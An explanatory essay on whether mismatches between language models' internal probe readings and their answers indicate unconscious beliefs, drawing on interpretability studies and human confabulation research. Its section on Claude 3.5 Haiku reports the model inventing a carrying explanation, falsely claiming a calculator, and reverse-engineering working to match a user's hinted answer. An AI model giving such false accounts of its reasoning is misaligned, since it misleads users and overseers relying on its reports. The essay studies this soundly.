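# Confabulated self-explanations and the inference from a language model's silence to an unconscious belief

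## From a probed belief and a missing report to an unconscious belief

An unconscious belief is, roughly, a belief that guides what someone does although they cannot report it. Philosophers have long attributed such beliefs to people. The question now comes up for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, because what a model writes in answer to a question does not always match what the numbers inside it encode at that moment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes comparing the two as a key strategy in lie detection, in which researchers try to identify a model's "beliefs" from its internal states and then look for mismatches with its outputs. A mismatch could mean that the model is lying, but it could also mean that the model holds a belief it cannot put into words. Calling that belief "unconscious" means only that the model cannot report it,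 and leaves open whether the model has experiences.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give a case of this kind in *Inside-Out*. They asked Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine of the same name, and "BMW" was by far the model's most probable answer. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. The shorter "Volvo", which is also correct, did appear, though its probability was only about one in eighty. The researchers then applied a probe, a small classifier, to the model's internal states. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "BMW" next to last.

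| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability that the model writes it | Probability of "True" when the model has to check it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

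### Probes and interventions

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe takes activations as its input and predicts some property from them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard linear form:

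ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are numbers the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction, such as a probability. Training on labelled examples adjusts W and b to make the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, but doesn't change the language model.

In the Volvo study, the labels were "correct" and "incorrect". Gekhman and colleagues gave the model a question and a candidate answer, and used the resulting activations as the probe's input. They trained mostly on questions the model already answered correctly, because in those cases it plausibly encoded the difference between right and wrong. The positive example was the model's own right answer, and the negative example was a wrong answer sampled with more randomness. They trained a probe on every layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions.

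The test used about 1,700 further questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers paired every correct candidate with every incorrect one and counted how often the correct answer had the higher score. On the Volvo question, the probe ordered all eight pairs correctly, while the model's own probability of writing each answer ordered only three correctly. Across three models and four kinds of fact, the probe beat every score computed from the model's output probabilities. The average relative improvement was 40%, but it was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. On 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one even though no correct answer had appeared in 1,000 samples.

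However, a probe's ranking of answers doesn't establish whether it would classify any one of them as correct. The probe's score for "Volvo Buses" was 0.465, which is below one half, so a yes-or-no classification would have labelled it "incorrect". Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe may pick up a feature that merely accompanies the property, that a sufficiently flexible probe can fit noise, and that later layers may never use the information. To guard against fitting noise, researchers retrain the probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

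Whether the model uses the information is a matter for interventions, in which researchers change an activation and watch the output. Suppose w is the direction in the activations that a probe has learned. Then

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

removes the part of h that lies along w. If the model now does worse at a task that should depend on the property, it probably relied on that part. If nothing changes, little follows, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Researchers can also copy the relevant part of an activation from a run on one text into a run on another (activation patching), or add a multiple of a chosen direction, h̃ = h + αv, and see whether the output moves the way they predicted (steering).

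Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, intervened on the same kind of mismatch as in the Volvo case. They trained two probes on the same activations, a knowledge probe that predicts the correct option and a prediction probe that predicts the option the model will choose. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B was correct 56.7% of the time and the knowledge probe 76.3%. The model and the probe picked the same option on only 62.1% of the questions. The researchers then computed the smallest change to the activation that would make the prediction probe's readings match the knowledge probe's. Applying this change at six layers raised the model's accuracy to 73.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B gained less, from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its knowledge probe reached 80.1%.

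The result is good evidence that the directions found by the prediction probe steer the model's answers. It is weaker evidence about the knowledge probe's directions, because the researchers used a formula to transfer the reading from one set of directions to the other. The result doesn't show whether the unaltered model uses that knowledge.

### The inference in four steps

A probe's reading and a missing report together invite the following inference, where p is any statement, such as "Volvo Buses makes the B58":

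1. The model represents p as true.
2. Someone asks the model, and it does not report p.
3. So p is inaccessible to the model.
4. So p is an unconscious belief of the model.

Step 1 depends on the probe. A probed belief is a state that a probe classifies as the model taking p to be true, and it may or may not be an actual belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes one reason for doubt, which is that a change of context easily modifies what a language model believes.

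Step 2 rests on a self-report, meaning anything a model says about its own beliefs, states or reasoning. A question about buses may amount to a request for a self-report, because people commonly find out what they believe about a thing by considering the thing. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, takes from Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle the view that a person who wants to know what she believes the capital of Nicaragua to be works out what the capital is. If the same holds for a model, the answer "BMW" can be taken as a report of its belief about the B58.

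Step 3 infers "cannot report" from "does not report", which is a much weaker claim. A model does not report p if it fails to state p on some occasion. It cannot report p, and p is inaccessible to it, only if it would fail to state p under every suitable question. Gekhman and colleagues sampled a thousand answers to each question but used only one wording of it, to save computation, so their samples don't show whether the model would also fail under other wordings.

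The table also gives results for a different kind of question, in which Gemma had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. For "Volvo Buses", the answer it never writes itself, Gemma gave "True" a probability of 0.980. But it gave "True" the same probability for "BMW Group" and 0.941 for "BMW", and agreeing with nearly every plausible candidate hardly counts as reporting one of them. The Volvo case shows that the model does not report the answer under one wording of the question, but leaves open whether it can.

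Rewording a question can change what a model reports about itself. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. The model replied that it had no such setting. They then set the temperature low, reminded the model that it had one, and asked whether it was high or low. The model said it had no direct access to its parameters but correctly estimated that the temperature was relatively low, citing the consistency of its recent replies. When the temperature was high, the same question did not produce an accurate answer. This test used no probe, so it does not show a probed belief, but anyone who had stopped after the first reply would have overestimated the model's ignorance.

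*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a 2026 paper on deception research, discusses an experiment that compared a model's original answer with its later answer to a simpler question. The paper objects that the later answer does not establish what the model believed when it gave the original one.

### Where the last step comes from

Step 4 takes its idea of unconscious belief from philosophy, largely from work on self-deception. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes a businesswoman who sees signs that her firm will fail, maintains that things are picking up, and even takes out a loan. If deceiving oneself were like deceiving somebody else, she would have to believe both that the firm will fail and that it will not. One way to explain her case is to say that she has the unwelcome belief but that it doesn't inform what she says. Van Leeuwen attributes such a view to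 Robert Audi, citing *Self-deception, action, and will* (1982). On this view, she unconsciously knows that the firm will fail and merely avows that it will recover, where an avowal is a state tied to speech and little else. In Brian McLaughlin's version, she has two full beliefs, but only the comforting one is accessible to consciousness. If a model is described in the same way as the businesswoman, its answer is the avowal and the probed belief is what it really thinks.

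Philosophers who credit the businesswoman with an unconscious belief that her firm is in trouble do so because it explains why she avoids her accountant. Steps 1 to 3 include no comparable behaviour, only a reading of activations. A belief that guides nothing would not be an unconscious belief in Audi's sense or any other useful one. Self-deception also requires a motive, usually a wish that things were otherwise, and no such motive is part of the inference.

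Philosophers also disagree about the human case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) reports that many hold that ordinary self-deception needs no unconscious belief. On Alfred Mele's account, the best known of this kind, the businesswoman handles the evidence that her firm will fail in a biased way and never believes that it will. Audi objects, in a passage Van Leeuwen quotes, that this loses the tension between what a self-deceiver avows and what she knows. A model whose activations encode p while its answers contradict p could fit Mele's description as well as Audi's, because it might have the information without the belief.

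The other source is the philosopher Ned Block's notion of access consciousness, which he set out in 1995. A state is conscious in this sense when its content is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. The notion suits language models because it concerns what a system can do with information, not what it experiences. It supports step 4 less than one might expect, because Block gave reportability the least weight of the three conditions. His reason was that an animal without language can still reason and act on what it perceives, though he thought reportability was often the best practical guide to access consciousness. A model that reasoned from p but could not state it would be an awkward middle case on his account. The inference makes it a clear case by using a narrower definition, on which a belief is unconscious if it guides behaviour and is inaccessible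 to self-report.

### Silence and confabulation

Silence, in what follows, is any answer that fails to state the probed belief. It comes in four kinds, and the Volvo question will do for all of them:

- Leaving it out: the model describes the bus at length and names no maker.
- Saying "I don't know": the model replies that it has no information on who built the B58.
- Denying it: to the question whether Volvo Buses built the B58, the model answers no.
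- Giving something else in its place: the model answers "BMW", as Gemma did.

Only the second of these sounds like a failure of access, and a model can produce it for other reasons. Any of the four may also be withholding, where the model consults the state but does not report it because of its training, an instruction or a strategy. A model may also give a persona's opinion in place of its own because somebody asked it to play the part. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines whether models that take on personas with a historically different worldview say things in the role that differ from what they internally treat as true.

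A model may also make up its answer. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it has no way of doing. They think the description imitates the human self-reports in the model's training data. They count a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes, and they found no good reason to think that this one had such a causal link.

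This is confabulation, a sincere-sounding account of one's own states or reasoning that was not produced by consulting them. People do it too. Keeling discusses how readily they make up reasons when asked why they hold an attitude, and she distinguishes this provoked kind from the spontaneous kind, in which nobody has asked. An account that is true by luck is still a confabulation, because the term depends on how the account was produced. Writers on AI also use the word for invented facts about the world, which are more often called hallucinations. "BMW makes the Volvo B58" may be one, and a reader could find the error with a reference book on buses. But to find out whether the model made up its account of how it arrived at "BMW", one has to look at what the model computed. Models make up accounts of their own reasoning even for simple addition.

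A model's failure to report a belief is evidence that it can't access the belief only if the process that produces its self-reports draws on its beliefs. If that process makes up answers without using those beliefs, the model will fail to report even beliefs it could have reported.

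## How a model adds two numbers and how it says it does

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's account of how it did a simple sum with a partial record of how it had computed the answer. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model from October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59, with the instruction to answer in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. The partial record contained no such step.

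### Attribution graphs

The record is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from a particular text to a particular word of output. These graphs are hard to draw because a single unit, or "neuron", in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to stand in for part of the model.

Language models of this type have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers process the information at each position. The second network imitates the MLP layers. Each of its units, which the researchers call features, is rarely active, and a person can often tell what activates one, such as a number ending in 6. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and on average about 235 were active at each position.

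Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method in full. Each arrow in a graph runs from one feature, s, to a later one, t, and has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. The arrows that arrive at a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if the total passes a threshold.

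The stand-in doesn't match the model perfectly, so for each text the researchers add an error term wherever the two differ. They also copy the attention patterns from the model's original run and hold them fixed. With these corrections the stand-in gives exactly the model's output on that text, but it may compute that output differently. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model.

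A full graph can have millions of connections. An algorithm removes the least influential parts, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold but loses roughly a fifth of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label each group.

### From 36 + 59 to 95

Labelling features is easier for addition than for most tasks because it is possible to try every case. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A diagonal line meant that a feature tracked the sum, and a grid meant that it tracked something like the last digits of the two numbers.

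In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "add something near 57" feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and this feeds into one for "the sum is near 92". A parallel path works out the last digit. It starts from features for a number ending in 9, goes on to a feature for adding a 6-ending number to a 9-ending one, and arrives at "the sum ends in 5". The two paths then combine. Of the numbers that end in 5, the nearest to 92 is 95. (Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of middling precision, which the shorter account leaves out.)

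In the school method, 6 and 9 make 15, and carrying the 1 raises the number of tens from eight to nine. The computation in the graph doesn't require this carry, because its rough estimate is already in the nineties.

The features in the middle of each path work like entries in a lookup table, and Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs something of the kind. Suppose a single feature is to recognise that two numbers add up to 5. Its total input is one contribution from the first number plus another from the second. If f(x, y) stands for that total, then

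f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both push the feature past its threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must do so as well, and neither of those makes 5. So no feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Other features have to recognise particular pairs first. Claude 3.5 Haiku has in effect memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have.

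Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual value:

| Features suppressed | Effect |
|---|---|
| A number ending in 6 | The model confidently answers 98 |
| A number ending in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| Rough size of the two numbers | The size path weakens, and the last-digit path carries on |
| The pair 6 and 9 | The answers spread over a range of about 5 |
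| "The sum is 95" | The answers spread more widely |

These results are good evidence that the size of the answer and its last digit come from largely separate paths, but weaker evidence for the exact arithmetic. The answer 98 ends in 8, as 9 + 9 would, though by the same logic the second row should read 92. Ameisen and colleagues advise treating such numerology with caution.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. So the model uses the same feature for addition in quite different settings, not just in the prompt about 36 + 59.

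### The model's explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. The graph contains a step that pairs 6 with 9, which resembles adding the ones. The researchers found nothing that corresponds to carrying the 1 or to the sum 3 + 5 + 1.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" attributes the mismatch to a difference in how the model learned to explain sums and how it learned to do them. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to do them through backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to improve its predictions. Any internal method that produces 95 after "36 + 59 =" predicts that text well. To predict a text in which a pupil explains the sum, the model has to produce what pupils usually write, which is a description of carrying. Training on either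 kind of text doesn't push the model to make its explanation match its own method.

Some other explanations look less likely. The model may still have access to the features involved in the sum after it has written 95, because attention layers can bring information from earlier positions to later ones. It also has the words to describe its method, since "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately" is ordinary English. The model can also come close to writing down intermediate results. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards writing 9 unless the context shows that there is more to do.

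If a model learns to explain addition separately from learning to add, then training it on accurate descriptions of its own workings should bring its explanations closer to its computations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) provides some evidence for this, describing models that learned to give explanations consistent with the results of interpretability methods. Across three types of question, the explanations seemed to benefit from privileged access, meaning that a model could use information about itself that an outside observer would lack. This makes the separate-learning account more plausible, but it does not show that the account is right about Haiku, and Lindsey and colleagues offer no experiment on the point. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), says only that the mismatch between the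 model's explanation and its method "may reflect" the difference in how it learns the two.

### The calculator that wasn't there

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at problems where the model wrote out its working before it answered. One required the cosine of 23423, which Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot compute directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, which is false even without the evidence of the graph, because it had none. The graph suggests that the model guessed the number, and the researchers saw no sign of a real calculation. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true.

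The paper does not claim that there was no calculation. Its method is incomplete, and the model might, for example, have used the fact that the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1. The summary for general readers omits this qualification and states the absence of evidence more strongly.

In another version of the problem, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5, the next step in the problem. (In radians the true value is about 0.755.) According to the graph, the model had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written working consistently ended at the new one.

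The model did not treat every problem this way. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64 and got 8, as its written working showed. It reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

The case with the user's hint is the best supported of these examples of false working, because the researchers found the steps that produced 0.8 and could disrupt them. The evidence therefore doesn't depend on something being absent from a graph. The graph did not show why the model attended to the hint.

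### How much one exchange can show

Lindsey and colleagues print a single exchange about 36 + 59. They don't report how often the model gave the same explanation, or whether it gave a similar one for other sums or under other wordings. It very likely would, since almost any text about addition describes the school method. But one exchange isn't enough to estimate how often it does, or to tell whether a better question would have got a better answer.

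The researchers' original graph was for the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=", and the model might have added differently in conversation. So they computed another graph for the conversation, tracing back from the answer 95, and found the same set of features. They did not report a graph that traced back from the words of the explanation, such as "carried the 1". The evidence that the explanation was a confabulation is therefore indirect. The model described steps that the researchers couldn't find, and imitation of human explanations would account for that description.

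The graphs could also have missed a carry. They leave out how the model forms its attention patterns, they show only active features though suppressed features can matter too, and they contain error terms that can't be interpreted. The stand-in model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of successes. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to attention patterns.

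The interventions don't rule out that the model carries a 1, either. Suppressing the 6 led the model to answer 98, which fits 9 + 9. That sum also exceeds ten, so a model using the school method would have carried a 1 and given the same answer. Replacing 6 and 9 with a pair such as 1 and 2 would have been more informative. A model that carries would then get 83, while one that combines a last digit with a rough total near 92 would get 93. Ameisen and colleagues don't report this test.

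The question "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous. It can be a request for a description of what went on in someone's head, but people also use it to mean "how is this done?" or "show me that it's right". A teacher who asks a pupil this usually wants working that the class can follow. As an answer to that kind of request, Haiku's reply is correct, and it would not be a confabulation because it would not be an account of the model's own reasoning.

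The wording of the reply counts somewhat against this reading, since the model wrote in the first person and the past tense. However, people also write "I carried the 1" when they set out a proof for someone else, and the model learned from what people write. A follow-up question could have settled the matter, such as "Setting aside the standard method, did you estimate the total?" The calculator case is not ambiguous in this way, because the model presented a number as the output of a device, which was false however one reads the problem.

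The addition case shows that a model's explanation of a sum can be fluent and correct and still differ from the best available description of how the model did it. Anthropic says in its summary that the model seems to be "unaware" of its method, but that is a further conclusion, and a single question is weak evidence for it. It is a separate question whether a model that misreports its method is also unreliable when it reports its beliefs.

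### How other models add

If other models do carry digits when they add, Haiku's explanation might be closer to the truth than its graph suggests. Transformers can learn to carry. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers and found that its algorithm computes carries. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) gives a reason to expect this. Attention can bring together digits from different positions, which is most of what the school method requires. But these small networks had little to learn except arithmetic. Models trained on general text seem to add in other ways, which researchers have described in several different terms.

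Nikankin and colleagues proposed that such a model uses a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result. No neuron carries out the whole procedure, but together they favour the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues found much the same in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but could also trace how some heuristics feed into others. They suggest calling the mechanism a "graph of heuristics".

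In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers in a form that resembles a helix, which encodes both a number's size and its position on several circles. On a circle with ten positions, 36 and 26 fall in the same place because both end in 6. Adding then works like turning the hand of a clock. To add 6 and 9, the hand moves six tenths of a turn and then nine tenths, which leaves it half a turn from zero, at 5, the last digit of 15. Other circles have periods such as 2, 5 and 100, and combining them with the size narrows the answer down. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar split, in which MLP layers mainly approximate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly compute remainders, such as whether it is odd or even.

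Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. In one example, a model is adding 347 + 231, which is 578. They replace the activations of its units neurons with those from a run on 261 + 512, which is 773, and the answer becomes 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, such interventions changed the model's answer to the intended one in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In this account the tens digit has its own circuit, while in the graph of 36 + 59 it comes from a rough total. The two are hard to compare directly, because 36 + 59 has a carry and the main tests of Baeumel and colleagues used only sums without one. They also ran a supplementary experiment on sums with carries in Llama 3 8B and concluded that the same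 mechanisms were at work.

All of these accounts describe several partial computations that run in parallel, and most separate the size of the answer from its last digit or remainder. They also suggest that Anthropic's stand-in network did not create the pattern found in Haiku. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of addition feature among the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, including one neuron that tracks the last digit of the sum and another that tracks its tens digit.

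Direct searches for a carried 1 have been less successful. For *MIB* (2025), a collection of tests for interpretability methods, researchers gave a Llama model pairs of sums, one with a carry and one without, and swapped the activations that might hold the carry. The method seemed to work on pairs in which the carry always went together with a particular tens digit, but there the swap might simply have moved the tens digit. On randomly chosen pairs, where the two no longer went together, the method failed completely.

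Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found something similar in the more recent Olmo-3-7B. Probes could read from its activations whether a column of a sum needed a carry, but adding the probe's direction to the activations didn't change the carry in the answer. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the intended answer in only 12.5% of 64 test pairs, and copying whole activations never produced it. Dalton points out that the model may spread its carries over many places, or the interventions may have targeted the wrong ones, so a carry may exist in a form that nobody has isolated. But nothing in the evidence resembles the sequence of steps that Haiku described.

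Dalton's study also examined working that Olmo wrote out before it answered. Dalton blocked the model from attending to particular statements in that working. In the fully trained model, blocking statements about carries disturbed what followed more than blocking comparable random statements did. So a model that writes "carry the 1" before answering may be using the carried 1. But Haiku wrote about carrying only after it had answered, so those words can't have helped produce its answer.

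Claude 3.5 Haiku is now two years old, and a brief search turned up no study that both asks a newer model how it did a sum and traces how it did it, though one may exist. Dalton comes closest, but examined models' working rather than the explanations they gave afterwards. Researchers outside Anthropic have been able to run this experiment since May 2025, when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for drawing attribution graphs of models with public weights. A comparison with people would also be useful. Jack Lindsey, who led the Haiku study, told Scientific American that humans may not really know how they do sums in their heads either.

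## What studies of human self-report learned about silence and invention

People can't always say how they reach their answers either. The psychologist George Miller noted in 1962 that most people can give their mother's maiden name at once, but if asked how they came up with it, they can only reply that it came to them. He held that people are conscious of the results of their thinking but not of the process. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, pointed out that this example concerns memory, where people readily admit that they have no explanation. But people fluently answer questions such as "Why do you like him?", and Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where those answers come from.

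### Reasons for choosing a pair of stockings

In one of their experiments, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

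In another experiment, 81 male students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but hardly any gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. However, for one of the eight target words, 2.4 times as many students reported an influence as the pairs had probably affected, so some of those reports must have been guesses.

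Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by asking themselves what would be a plausible cause. They had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without two descriptive passages. The passages made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but most students who had read them thought the passages had increased it. Students who saw the passages only afterwards predicted almost exactly the same pattern of effects. If people can predict an effect without having experienced it, those who report it may also be relying on a general theory.

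An accurate report can also come from a general theory. Stockbrokers can say with some accuracy which indicators they rely on, but they may be repeating what they learned in training. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed "causal theory controls", in which researchers measure how much a person's report improves on a prediction based on, for example, her beliefs about what the average stockbroker does.

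Nisbett and Wilson distinguished content from process, building on a contrast that Miller and the psychologist Ulric Neisser had drawn in the 1960s. A content report states what a person believes, feels or intends, while a process report states how the person reached an answer. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and currently sensing, and that they know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. They thought people overestimate their access to process partly because they can report intermediate results. An acquaintance told them he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, but this didn't explain how he had remembered his uncle's. A probed belief is content, so the stocking experiment alone gives little reason to expect that a model couldn't report it.

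Some of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed do concern content, though. In a 1967 experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up at slides announcing an electric shock but not at pictures of snakes. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew that the sounds were not their heartbeat. But the two groups did not differ in how frightened of snakes they said they were. In most of the experiments of this type that Nisbett and Wilson found, people's behaviour changed but their reported feelings did not. Such results come closer to showing an unconscious belief than the stocking experiment does, because people's behaviour suggests a different attitude from the one they report.

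### Objections to Nisbett and Wilson

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. Without a definition, a defender of the claim can say that anything people report correctly is content rather than process, so no evidence could count against it. Smith and Miller also objected to the statistical tests in several of the studies. They reanalysed one by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which students judged a job applicant and said what had influenced them. They found clear evidence that the students had some access to their own reasons.

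The stocking experiment is also harder to interpret because the effect of position is visible only in the choices of the whole group. Each person saw one arrangement and chose once, so she could not tell whether she would have chosen the same pair at the other end of the row. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people may have been right that something else mattered more, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

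*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the experiment fail to identify what introspection was supposed to detect. For example, suppose the last pair's position made it look finer, and a shopper chose it because it looked finer. If she says so, she reports her reason correctly but misses what caused it.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon responded in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) with a theory of when reports are reliable. They argued that people can report what they are attending to or attended to a moment ago, but fill the gap by inference if researchers ask too late or ask about something they never attended to. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommended having people think aloud during a task. Nisbett and Wilson had already acknowledged that their studies could not show what people might report if interrupted in the middle of a process. Both sides accepted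 that people often make up answers when asked "why" afterwards. They disagreed about whether this shows a limit on what people can access or only a poor way of asking.

### An explanation without the information

Nobody could tell what had caused any one person's choice in the stocking experiment, but researchers working with split-brain patients knew much more about the cause. Surgeons had cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. Visual information from the left of the point a person is looking at goes first to the right hemisphere, and information from the right goes first to the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people. Researchers can therefore show a picture to one hemisphere of a split-brain patient, and largely keep it from the other, by flashing it briefly to one side.

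Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage patient known as P.S., whose case they described in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. With his right hand he chose a chicken, which matched the claw, and with his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, he chose a shovel, which matched the snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

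The reply doesn't mention snow. The left hemisphere had information about the claw and could see which pictures he had pointed to, but it had not received the picture that led him to choose the shovel. P.S. could have said that he didn't know why he had picked the shovel. Instead, apparently without hesitation, he gave an explanation that fitted what he could see. Gazzaniga later called the system that produces such explanations the "interpreter".

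This is the clearest human example of someone giving an account that they could not have based on the relevant information. It is one exchange with one patient, though Gazzaniga and his colleagues reported similar ones. It also doesn't show that P.S. had no way to report the information. He had unusually good language in his right hemisphere and could spell out answers with his left hand, using letter tiles. When the researchers asked what job he wanted, he said aloud that he wanted to be a draughtsman, but when they put the question to his right hemisphere, he spelled out "automobile race", an answer they would have missed if they had accepted only speech.

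The separation may also be less complete in some people. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues described two patients who could say whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their field of vision, although they could not compare pictures on opposite sides. So a researcher has to check what reached the speaking hemisphere for each patient and task, rather than assume it from the operation.

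### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) put people with intact brains in a comparable situation. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, in some rounds, asked why the participant had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

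After the researchers removed two people who had seen how the trick worked, 354 swaps remained. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even counting every swap they identified in an interview afterwards. The similarity of the two faces made no difference, but people noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found a similar result with jam and tea. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

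Participants who missed a swap usually explained a choice they had not made. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, which cannot have been their original reason. Others described the face they had chosen, for example praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so the original choice had left some trace. Most explanations were too general to assign to either face.

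Independent raters compared the explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, that people also make up their explanations when the photographs haven't been swapped. The ratings don't establish this, because an explanation based on memory and an invented one can sound equally confident. But they show that the tone of a self-report is poor evidence of where it came from.

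The low detection rate also depends on how the experimenters questioned participants. In the interview afterwards, they began with general questions and moved to more specific ones. If they had stopped after asking whether anything about the experiment had seemed odd, they would have recorded only one detection beyond those made at the time. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if their task had been to look for them.

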